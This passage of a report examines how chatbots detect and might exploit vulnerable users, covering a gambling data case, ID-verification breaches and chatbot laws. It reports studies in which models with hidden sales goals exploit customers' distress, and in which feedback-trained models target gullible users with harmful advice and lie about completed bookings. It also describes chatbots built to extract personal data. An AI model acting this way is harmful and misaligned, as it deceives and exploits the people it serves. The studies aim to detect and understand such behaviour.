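The main court case is *RTM v Bonne Terre*. RTM, a problem gambler whose name is not public, used Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG) between 2017 and 2019. He argued that SBG had unlawfully used his data for personalised marketing "which he could not handle and which fed his compulsive behaviour", as quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary, *RTM v Bonne Terre*.

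RTM won at first in the High Court, which ruled in January 2025 that SBG had collected his data through cookies without sufficient consent and had profiled him for marketing, according to Insurance Journal's *Sky Betting Illegally Collected Gambler’s Data, Court Rules* (2025). The judge accepted that RTM had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but held that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely.

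SBG appealed and won in April 2026. According to the summary of the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the customer did something to signify agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to show what was in the customer's mind, and whether the customer was vulnerable is irrelevant to the test.

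SBG and the data-protection regulator had both suggested that it could matter whether SBG knew, or should have known, that its customer was a problem gambler. The Court of Appeal rejected this too. So, oddly, a flag on RTM's account identifying him as a problem gambler would not by itself have made his consent invalid.

The court also ruled that the judge was not entitled to find that SBG used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing, and was wrong to treat SBG's profiling as necessarily unlawful. It sent the case back to the High Court. The law firm Lewis Silkin's commentary, *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026), notes that some of the court's side remarks may have left a different line of argument open. Accounts from early 2025 that treat the case as proof that SBG illegally targeted an addict are out of date. The case still illustrates the motive well, but no court finding about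 exploitation still stands.

### A chatbot with a hidden sales goal

A business may need to add only one sentence to its chatbot's instructions to make it exploit customers. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of adding such a sentence.

The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. In one, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The researchers first recorded which option each of 15 models recommended when it had no goal. They then set the other option as the business's goal, in instructions the customer couldn't see. The customer's message contained either a sign of vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or the opposite statement. One model that had recommended the refund 20 times out of 20 began recommending the voucher, and gave the customer's lack of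 money as the reason.

The researchers counted a reply as exploiting the customer if it used what they had disclosed as a reason, or as pressure, to choose the business's option. Let *e* be the share of replies that do this. The targeting effect is

(*e* with goal − *e* without goal, vulnerable customers) − (*e* with goal − *e* without goal, other customers).

A positive result means that the goal increased exploitation more for vulnerable customers than for the others.

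Across nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the business's option rose from 13.9% without a goal to 54.1% with one. The targeting effect was 6.7 percentage points for customers in distress and 10.4 for those short of money. These effects rose to 11.6 and 15.8, respectively, when the instructions promised the model points for success and told it to think about what the customer wanted and feared. With the plain instruction, the newest Gemini model showed effects of 19.4 and 21.6.

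Not every vulnerability had this effect. The models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said they knew a lot, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. Exploitation also varied widely by model. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the business's option, while GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% of replies. But GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money, and it advised one of them not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to be selling.

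Outsiders can detect some of this exploitation. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector that could tell exploitative sales pushes from ordinary ones with 83% accuracy, using the customer's message and the chatbot's reply. But it was much harder to detect whether a push came from the business when the business had told the chatbot to hide its goal. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, detectors trained only on open sales goals scored between 53% and 61%. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training raised the score for models the detector hadn't seen from 53% to 84%.

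The customers were invented and sent only one message each, so the study shows what chatbots will say but not whether people would act on it. Other research suggests that people often would. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) in which advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden aim. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. However, Akbulut and colleagues (2026) found in a study of 10,101 people that how often a model tried to manipulate them did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

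None of the chatbots in Jiang and colleagues' tests had a vulnerability flag. Customers mentioned their troubles in passing, and the models used what they said. This supports the third premise by showing how easily a business could profit from vulnerability, but it also suggests that leaving out a flag doesn't prevent exploitation.

### Exploitation that nobody intended

A chatbot could learn to exploit vulnerable people even if its developer didn't intend it to. Companies can train a model on user ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a reply. This training makes highly rated replies more common, whether users liked them because they were useful or because they were flattering.

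In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In one set of conversations, it acted as a therapist to people struggling with a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft. Another copy of the model played the user and scored each reply. The researchers trained the model on the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as bad ones, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

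Most of the simulated users gave high scores to good advice. A minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave high scores to a therapist who encouraged them to give in. The model also saw a short background note on each user, and the notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else. In an example from a version where every user was gameable, the model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was clever, and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

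The reason 2% was enough is the same as in the warranty example. If a model can tell its users apart, the reply that earns the most from a gullible user doesn't depend on how many other users are gullible. The number matters only when the model is unsure whom it is talking to. In one variation, half the users were gameable, and the researchers gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so the model had to work out the difference during the conversation. The trained model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

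Another variation is more worrying because it suggests that deleting sensitive data may not solve the problem. The only difference between the two groups was their favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and it did so faster than when the notes implied that they were gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. If so, an explicit flag could be slightly less dangerous in training than a harmless-looking detail that correlates with vulnerability.

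The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the mixture. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some tasks. But in a task where the chatbot tried and failed to book tickets, it learned to talk users out of booking, whereas without the filter it had learned to lie that the booking had succeeded.

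Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored about the same as the original model on tests of flattery and toxicity, because those tests rarely contained the cues that triggered its harmful advice. A similar model, made to write out its reasoning before replying, nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

All of this happened in simulation. The researchers designed the gameable users to reward harmful advice, and in the main test they gave the model a description that made those users easy to find. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Some real people probably give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that tells them to have another drink, but the study can't show how many. It shows that ordinary training methods can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often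 they do.

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This supports the claim that training on user ratings can make a real product behave worse. But the flattery affected users in general, and nobody seems to have shown that ChatGPT singled out the vulnerable ones. There also seems to be no published study that repeats Williams and colleagues' experiment using real users. Jiang and colleagues' results come from instructions, so they can't substitute for one.

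### What an outsider could learn from a conversation

A stored flag marking vulnerable users would be convenient for someone who steals or buys a company's data. But they could get much of the same information from the conversations, according to *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers took 240 profiles from an American health survey, 80 for each of three levels of psychological distress. Claude played each person in a conversation with a chatbot and was instructed to treat personal details as private and not to volunteer them. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each finished conversation and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, including their age, job, level of distress and history of counselling. It could make up to three guesses for each fact,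 in order of confidence.

A fact counted as exposed only if a guess matched the profile. The researchers scored this in two ways, by the model's first guess alone and by whether any of its three guesses was right. On average, the model found enough evidence to guess at nine of the 21 facts. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of the three was right 94.3% of the time. A single conversation therefore exposed about 33% of the person's profile on the stricter measure and 41% on the looser one.

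The most striking results come from the generous measure, which allows the model three guesses per fact. By that measure, 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive facts about mental health, and 45% exposed all six. However, one of the six is the level of distress, which has only three possible values, so three different guesses are bound to include the right one, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The model's first guess about distress was right 64.8% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. Whether someone is currently in counselling has a similar problem, because two guesses cover both yes and no.

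The invented people also talked about their mental health more than people did in transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both groups disclosed almost the same total number of facts, but the mix was different.

| Fact | Disclosed in invented conversations | Disclosed in real counselling | First guess right, if disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions, past or current | 97.5% | 57.5% | 94.9% |
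| Level of distress | 95.8% | 48.1% | 64.8% |
| Age | 47.1% | 87.7% | 86.7% |

If the first guesses stayed as accurate at the real rates of disclosure, the chance of exposing someone's mental health conditions would fall from about 92% to 55%, and the chance of exposing their level of distress from 62% to 31%. The chance of exposing their age would rise from 41% to 76%. These estimates are rough because people may say different things to a counsellor than to a chatbot, and what they say may be harder to interpret. They still suggest that one conversation often contains enough information for someone to create their own vulnerability flag.

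An outsider may not need stolen data to learn personal details about people. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots, some of which had instructions to collect personal details. Those chatbots collected significantly more of them than ordinary ones. Chatbots that offered sympathy and shared stories about other people worked best, and users were hardly more worried about their privacy with these than with an ordinary chatbot. Anyone who can write instructions for a chatbot and attract users to it could do the same.

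### Would the company know anyway?

One reply to the paradox is that a capable model will work out who is vulnerable even if the company builds no detector, so a formal flag adds little to what it could exploit. On this view, Δ*E* in the earlier comparison is close to zero.

The evidence supports this quite well for the model that writes the replies. The models in Jiang and colleagues' study used a customer's distress after reading about it once, and the model in Williams and colleagues' study learned to recognise gullible users without a flag. If a company chooses not to build a detector, its chatbot can still notice these vulnerabilities, but its safeguards may be unable to respond to them. Similarly, in Common Sense Media's test, ChatGPT acknowledged that testers had said they were 13 but left them in the adult version.

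The reply is weaker for other parts of the company. A model may be able to infer that a user is lonely, but the advertising department can't search its database for an inference that nobody has recorded. A flag turns the inference into a field that other software can read, and it may stay on the account long after the conversation. A flag confirmed by an age check is also more reliable than a guess. A company could recreate most of this by running a model over its stored conversations, but that would take much more effort than using an existing field, because somebody would have to decide to do it, pay for it and perhaps explain it to colleagues.

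How much the flags help an outsider depends on what the outsider obtains. Someone who has all the conversations can make their own flags, but at an assumed one cent per user, checking 900 million users would cost $9 million, which a large company could easily afford and most thieves could not. Someone who gets only a table of accounts and flags learns which users are minors or have been suicidal without reading any conversations. In that case, all the harm comes from the flags, and the company could have prevented it by not storing them.

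So the size of Δ*E* depends more on how the company stores and shares the flag than on whether it detects vulnerability at all. A distress classifier that changes one reply and keeps no record gives an advertiser or a thief almost nothing to use. Whether a company can reliably separate the protective use of a flag from its other uses depends on technology as well as policy.

### When a flag removes the motive

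Flagging people as vulnerable can also make them less profitable. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and its rules use vulnerability to decide who doesn't see them. The table combines OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* with the stricter detail in its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November.

| Situation | Adverts? |
|---|---|
| Adult on the Free or Go plan | Yes, where available |
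| Account identified or predicted as under 18 | No |
| Logged out | Possibly, if suitable for all ages |
| Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu plan | No |
| Conversation about a sensitive health condition or significant mental distress | No |
| Conversation showing unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT | No |
| Conversation showing grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship or similar | No |

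The policy also bans showing anyone adverts for diet pills, gambling or debt settlement. If OpenAI correctly identifies the 15-year-old as a minor, no advertiser can pay to reach her through ChatGPT. This is like cutting the shop's £10 gain in the warranty example to zero. The advertising business then gains nothing from knowing that she is insecure about her weight, though others might.

This is a good reply to the claim that a company always gains from knowing who is vulnerable, but it works only for people the system flags. If the age predictor misses the 15-year-old, she can see adverts on the Free plan, and if personalisation is on, OpenAI may use her past chats and memories to choose them. Her conversations about dieting should still be free of adverts if the system recognises them as health-related, but adverts can appear in her other conversations.

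Logged-out users are a strange case. ChatGPT gives them its under-18 content limits, yet it may show them adverts.

Under the rule, OpenAI also loses advertising revenue from every Free or Go account that moves to the teenage version, including the accounts of adults flagged by mistake. The earlier worked example had 45 million such adults. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to flag fewer people, though there is no public evidence that this has affected its unpublished threshold.

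The rules on sensitive conversations require the advertising system to detect grief before it can keep adverts away from someone who is grieving. OpenAI says that it considers the content and context of a conversation, including whether a personal situation is central to it, and that a passing reference doesn't necessarily rule out adverts. Someone who mentions being broke while asking for cheap recipes might still see one. OpenAI doesn't say in the policy how often the system gets this wrong, or whether it keeps a record of the conversations it excludes, which would be a list of users who were lonely, grieving or in financial trouble.

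OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and never see chats or personal details. It also says adverts run on separate systems from the chat model and don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, ChatGPT's advertising differs from the hidden sales goals that Jiang and colleagues tested, and advertisers couldn't use OpenAI's reports to find out who was vulnerable. The remaining risk is that OpenAI itself changes how it uses what it knows about users.

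Some of OpenAI's wording leaves room for advertising to teenagers later. Its *Strong Teen Safety Protections* states that adverts are "not currently shown to teens in any tier". *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that the exclusions apply during the test and that the company will expand as its safeguards mature. If OpenAI ever decided to advertise to teenagers, it would already have an estimate of which accounts belong to them. Age estimates can also have other commercial uses, as they would have in the shelved adult mode.

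## What does detection cost in privacy?

Detection takes away some of people's privacy even if nobody uses the resulting flag to exploit them. A company has to analyse all its users' behaviour, and an adult it mistakes for a minor may have to send another company a picture of their face or passport. Companies generally promise to delete these pictures quickly. But in 2025 an intruder obtained identity documents that users of Discord, a chat platform, had submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

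### One adult's data

If OpenAI's age predictor mistakes the 40-year-old nutritionist for a minor, it has already analysed the general topics they discuss, the hours when they are active and their account history. OpenAI stores the result as an age category, which the nutritionist can see in the account settings but can't edit.

The nutritionist could accept the teenage version, which normally requires no proof of age. If the nutritionist appeals, they send Persona a live selfie, an identity document or both. The document photo must show their full name, date of birth and face, though they may cover the document's number. If they send a document, Persona therefore learns their name, even though OpenAI only needs to know whether they are an adult.

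According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie and document within seven days of the check. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate and stores it under its general privacy policy. If the appeal succeeds, the nutritionist gets the adult version back, and OpenAI may then hold a confirmed date of birth where it previously had only a wrong guess.

On Claude, the same mistake would send the nutritionist to Yoti, which returns only a pass or a fail. Anthropic also uses Persona to verify some users' identities, for example when they try to use certain capabilities. This check has other purposes, but Anthropic may ban an account afterwards for reasons that include use by someone under 18. *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal. Persona may also use the data to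 improve its fraud prevention.

| Information | Who holds it | How long, according to the help pages |
|---|---|---|
| Age category of a ChatGPT account | OpenAI | No period given |
| Selfie or document from a ChatGPT appeal | Persona | Up to seven days after the check |
| Date of birth or age estimate from that appeal | OpenAI | No period given |
| Selfie and document from a Claude identity check | Persona, with access for Anthropic | A limit set by Anthropic, with no number of days given |

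Users have no way to check that a company keeps to these periods. Song (2026), Persona's chief executive, reports in *An independent code review of Persona’s data practices* that the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Persona's code and found that it limits the storage of biometric data to three years and lets each client choose a shorter period. The reviewers spent three weeks of engineering time on the code but had no access to clients' data, so they couldn't confirm that a ChatGPT user's selfie is deleted after a week. Song acknowledges that a company determined to hide something could do it in a way the code wouldn't reveal.

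Published statements about the same check can also differ. When Discord tried Persona in early 2026, it told some British users that their information would be stored for up to seven days. Elsewhere it said that documents were, in most cases, deleted immediately after the check (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). Both could be true if seven days was the maximum, but a user would not have known which to expect.

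Spain's data-protection authority fined Yoti €950,000 over its Digital ID app, including €250,000 for keeping data too long, according to PPC Land. Biometric Update reports that Yoti had kept location data for five years and, for 30 days, the videos it uses to check that a user is a live person. People can use Yoti's app to prove their age on Claude, but the case was about the app in general, and Anthropic's users may get different terms.

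### Analysing everyone to find a few

A company that looks for vulnerable users has to analyse everyone else too. In the earlier worked example, OpenAI analyses 900 million adults to find 88 million minors. The imbalance is much greater for distress. If 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, a classifier that covers everyone scans the messages of about 666 other people for each user who shows those signs.

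Since OpenAI exempts only verified users from age prediction, an adult who wants it to stop guessing their age has to give Persona a selfie or a passport. Some people may prefer a single check to being analysed indefinitely. But verification makes little sense for someone who objects to age prediction because they don't want companies to know more about them.

The alternatives are limited. Some accounts can't use the age check, and OpenAI's help page includes no promise to stop predicting the ages of people who object by email. Users can stop OpenAI from training its models on their chats, but that is a separate setting. Verified adults are exempt only from age prediction, so distress classifiers presumably still scan their conversations.

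### Stolen identity documents

The Discord theft is the closest known case to the nutritionist's appeal. Discord estimated in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that the intruder might have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users. A contractor had been using images of the documents to review age appeals. The intruder, who wanted a ransom from Discord, may also have obtained names, email addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and messages to customer-service staff.

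Discord blamed the contractor, 5CA. But 5CA said that it had not been hacked, that the incident had happened outside its systems, and that human error might be responsible. Zendesk, which makes the customer-service software involved, denied that its systems had been compromised, according to SecurityWeek. Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked* reports that the hackers claimed to have had access to Discord's Zendesk account for 58 hours through a support agent's login. If so, most of these statements could be true, because the hackers could have logged in without breaching 5CA's or Zendesk's systems.

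The hackers also claimed to have 2.1 million identity documents, 30 times Discord's figure. They were demanding a ransom, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, but Discord also had a reason to prefer a low estimate. The documents were in a customer-service system. Even if a company's age-check supplier deletes everything promptly, the company can still lose the copies that people send to its support staff when the check goes wrong.

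There seems to be no public report of anyone stealing users' images from Persona or Yoti. In February 2026 researchers found nearly 2,500 Persona files on the open internet, but the files contained program code. Persona's director of security wrote that an engineer had left readable versions of the code on a test site that held no customer data (Harris, 2026, *Post-incident review*). Any visitor's browser already downloads the same code in compressed form. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the exposure.

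The files caused alarm mainly because they described 269 kinds of check, including searches for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* later wrote that Persona had been comparing users' biometric data with government watchlists. Persona denies this and says that clients choose from a menu of checks. Reviewers at Trail of Bits confirmed that clients choose their checks, and found no biometric processing in the part of the system that searches watchlists. The incident is therefore weak evidence of harm to anyone who has appealed an age decision, though it did show users how much else their age checker sells.

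A much larger theft involved IDScan.net, a company that checks documents mostly in person. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported on 1 September 2026 that criminals were selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. The scans appeared to come from places such as car-rental desks and cannabis dispensaries. IDScan.net later confirmed that an intruder had access to part of its cloud storage from 4 April to 2 September.

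IDScan.net keeps every scan by default, and customers on its cheapest plan can't change this, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026). Ten of the 26 suppliers of document-checking equipment in a survey published nothing about how long they kept the images. Members of Congress have since questioned several identity-checking companies, including Persona, about their practices.

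Storing images for less time reduces how many a thief can take, but the size of the reduction depends on how long the thief has access. If a company receives *R* images a day and keeps each for *D* days, a thief who copies everything once gets about *R* × *D* images. A thief who stays for *T* days and copies new images as they arrive gets about *R* × (*D* + *T*).

Suppose a company receives 30,000 images a day:

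| Images kept for | Taken in a single theft | Taken by an intruder who stays for 151 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 210,000 | 4.7 million |
| 3 years | 33 million | 37 million |

The last column uses the length of the IDScan.net intrusion. Deleting images after a week makes a one-time theft over 150 times smaller, but a theft that goes unnoticed for five months only about eight times smaller. A long theft is a realistic worry, because the number of licences for sale from IDScan.net rose by almost 400,000 in one day, which suggests that the thieves were still collecting new ones.

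The harm from a stolen document can also be out of proportion to the reason for showing it. Schneier on Security's *One Million Passports Leaked Online* (2026) makes this point about another leak, which exposed almost a million passports that cannabis dispensaries had used to check customers' identities. An adult who shows ID so that ChatGPT will finish an essay is also risking a sensitive document for a minor reason. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by KrebsOnSecurity warned that the stolen licences could expose people who don't want to be found and can't easily change their faces, such as those fleeing domestic violence. An age check meant to protect vulnerable people can therefore be especially risky for some of them.

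### What people think of the inferences

People seem fairly relaxed about what a chatbot can infer from their conversations, with some strong exceptions. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that drew conclusions about people from their own ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users rated 215 of these conclusions. They had picked about half themselves, and the tool selected the rest from those it classified as most sensitive.

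Participants' average comfort was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 14 of the 18 gave at least one of the tool's conclusions a 1 or 2. Some of these conclusions were true but private, such as one about legal records and gender identity. Others were wrong. For example, one participant had pasted in a job advert, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. An age predictor could similarly mistake a parent who pastes in a child's homework for a child.

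People were much less comfortable with conclusions they found both intrusive and surprising (average comfort score 1.7) than with those they found intrusive but not surprising (3.2). Companies might therefore reduce discomfort by telling users in advance what they infer, although the ratings show only a correlation between surprise and discomfort.

Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the information. Average comfort was 3.8 if the chatbot company used a conclusion to improve its conversations, 2.6 if advertisers used it, and 2.3 if another company's software used it to act for the user. This partly supports keeping a vulnerability flag inside the company. However, nobody asked the participants about using a conclusion to restrict what they could do, which is what a flag for minors does. They were also willing to run a research tool on their chat histories, so they may be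 less worried about privacy than most people.

Discomfort might matter less if people could tell what they were revealing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed short texts to 240 American adults and asked which of eight facts about the writer, such as age or occupation, a language model could work out. In one text, the writer said that people had respected "me driving them around more" since the writer turned 30. A model could infer from this that the writer was a taxi driver.

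Participants correctly identified which fact a text gave away 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and worst on occupation, and were only slightly better than chance on age. The researchers then told them which fact the text gave away and asked them to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer that fact. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. Many rewrites changed the wording but left the clue in place. For example, one participant changed "driving them around" to giving them "rides".

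The texts were artificial, and people may take more care with their own secrets. But participants knew exactly what to hide, which ChatGPT's users don't. Careful wording also can't hide the time of day someone uses ChatGPT or the age of their account. So it would be unrealistic to expect people to protect themselves from age prediction by watching what they type.

### Does monitoring stop people from seeking help?

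People might not mention suicidal thoughts in a chat if they know that software scans for them and that a stranger may then read the chat. If many people held back, a distress classifier could leave some of those it is meant to help worse off. This objection is plausible but still an assumption. Monteiro and colleagues measured how people felt about inferences, and Wang and colleagues measured whether people could foresee and block them, but neither study looked at people deciding whether to ask for help.

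There is better evidence that identity checks put people off. In February 2026 Discord announced that it would apply its teenage settings to every account until the user proved their age. Users immediately brought up the stolen documents, and the next day Discord clarified that most people would not need to prove anything. Gizmodo mentions a Claude user who planned to leave because of Anthropic's links with Persona. But these people objected to handing over documents, which is weak evidence about whether someone in a crisis would stay silent.

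A company's usual performance figures could easily fail to show the effect. In the earlier example, 1,500 people in a million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity flagged 1,350 of them. If a tenth of the 1,500 kept quiet because of the scanning, the classifier would flag 1,215. Its measured sensitivity would still be 90%, because the 150 silent people would no longer count as cases. The company would also see fewer signs of distress, and might mistake this for an improvement.

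A company could test whether knowing about scanning deters people from mentioning suicidal thoughts by showing a random half of its users a more prominent notice and comparing how many in each half mention them. The result may depend on what happens after a message is flagged. Only the user sees a helpline banner, so it should deter fewer people than an alert to a parent. Some people may even say more because they hope someone will notice.

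### The case for using data the company already has

Defenders of age inference can reply that asking everyone for a document proving their age may be worse. A company could do this if it must treat minors differently and can't trust the birth dates people type in. Inference spares most people this request. Gioino reports that Discord expected to establish most users' ages from information it already had.

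Using a predictor could greatly reduce the number of people who have to send a selfie or document. In the worked example with a billion users, the predictor wrongly flags 45 million adults. Even if all of them appealed, Persona would receive 45 million selfies or documents, rather than the billion it would receive if everyone were checked, so a thief would have far less to steal. Teenagers whom the predictor correctly flags wouldn't have to send anything, and neither would adults willing to accept the teenage version.

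This is a strong argument against universal document checks. It is less convincing as an argument that inference hardly intrudes, because a company can learn something new from data it already holds. Twelve of the 18 people in Monteiro and colleagues' study objected to conclusions that fell outside their main reason for using ChatGPT. One used it mostly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions.

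The argument also depends on documents being the only alternative. Discord says that its video selfies never leave the user's device, and Biometric Update's *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* argues that the IDScan.net theft shows the advantage of estimating age from faces. Such a face check could leave nothing to steal, and it wouldn't require months of behavioural data. Every user would still have to complete it, including those who can't easily use a camera, and it would often be wrong about people close to 18.

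The comparison with document checks doesn't help with distress, because no identity document shows whether someone is suicidal. A company that doesn't want to scan conversations would have to either wait for people to ask for help or show everyone the helpline number.

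## What does the law require, and what does it forbid?

Several governments now require chatbot companies to look for users who are children or in danger. Other laws, especially in the EU, limit the profiling that this involves. A company may therefore have to look for suicidal users in California, while in Germany it may need users' explicit consent to record the result.

### California

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, with exceptions such as bots used only for customer service. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires companies to refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. To do this, a company needs a distress classifier or something like it.

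The law gave minors further protections, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, but only if the company "knows" that the user is a minor. It doesn't define "knows". A company that never checked anyone's age would know of very few minors, so the law gave companies a reason not to check ages. It is also unclear whether a company "knows" that a user is a minor when its age predictor estimates a 70% chance.

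On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, a replacement for these rules on minors. The law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must either determine its users' ages by set methods or give everyone the main protections for children, so not knowing a user's age will no longer be an excuse.

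Giving everyone the protections doesn't completely remove the need for age checks. A child's default settings will turn off the chatbot's memory and limit chats to one hour at a time and two hours a day. A company that applies these settings to everyone can't lift them for a user unless it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. The nutritionist would therefore have to stop chatting after two hours each day until the company knew they were an adult.

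The main method for determining age comes from another Californian law, AB 1043, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whoever sets up a phone or computer will enter the user's age, and the operating system will pass apps one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws*. An app's developer must request this signal when someone downloads and opens the app, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A developer that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores it.

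Under AB 1043, if a parent had set up the 15-year-old's phone with her real age, she could no longer get the adult version of ChatGPT just by entering an adult's birth date. The chatbot company would learn only her age range and wouldn't need a selfie. But the law doesn't require anyone to check the age entered on the device, and a child who borrows a parent's laptop would appear to be an adult. As passed in 2025, the law also required developers to rely on their own information if it showed clearly and convincingly that the device's age signal was wrong. A company that already predicts ages could therefore have more information it must act on than one that doesn't.

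SB 1119's rules on distress start on 1 July 2027. If a company that admits children finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a quick way to reach a helpline. If it has notified a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with the chats, it must keep for at least three years any conversation that shows the risk. Those records could help investigators and bereaved parents, but a thief would learn much more from them than from a flag.

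The law also bars companies from selling personal information from a child's chats or using it to target adverts at the child. Even when memory is turned off, a company may keep information it needs for the child's safety, so a safety note could still carry over from one chat to the next. A company may still use a child's age to choose suitable adverts, as long as it doesn't use that information to profile the child. OpenAI's current policy of showing no adverts to teenagers is stricter.

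Prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. These penalties raise a company's cost of missing a minor (*M* in the earlier formula) but not its cost of restricting an adult by mistake (*A*), so it has a reason to flag more people.

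The timetable also seems to leave a gap. SB 1119 removes the old duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new ones don't start until July. For those six months, neither law appears to require break reminders for minors.

### Proposals and rules elsewhere

The GUARD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 and that remains a proposal, would go further than California. In its original form, it would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. Companies could accept an identity document but not a typed-in birth date. If the bill passed in that form, the nutritionist would have to prove their age even if no predictor had ever flagged them as a possible minor.

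In Australia, a company's duties depend on what its chatbot can produce. Since 9 March 2026, industry codes registered by the country's online safety regulator have covered AI companions, among other services. Companies whose chatbots can generate material such as pornography or encouragement of self-harm must assess the risk to children and use age assurance where the codes require it. The codes don't require companies to find out the age of every user of every chatbot.

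The UK's Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks on some services since July 2025, mainly to keep children away from pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Asking users to state their own age doesn't qualify. The regulator, Ofcom, lists methods that could qualify, including facial age estimation and matching a face to an identity document. Guessing age from how someone uses a chatbot is not on the list, although the list isn't exhaustive.

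The Act was not written for chatbots. Ofcom says it covers a chatbot that lets users share content with each other, searches several websites or generates pornography. A companion chatbot that does none of these things can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content, but those rules are mostly about what a chatbot produces, so they would do less to make companies identify vulnerable users.

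Singapore, like California, has placed some of the responsibility outside the app. Since April 2026, its app stores have had to stop under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps. Koh reports that the stores can determine a user's age from documents, credit cards, faces or patterns of use.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China imposes the most direct legal duty to notice a user's emotional state. Its interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, unless these involve such interaction.

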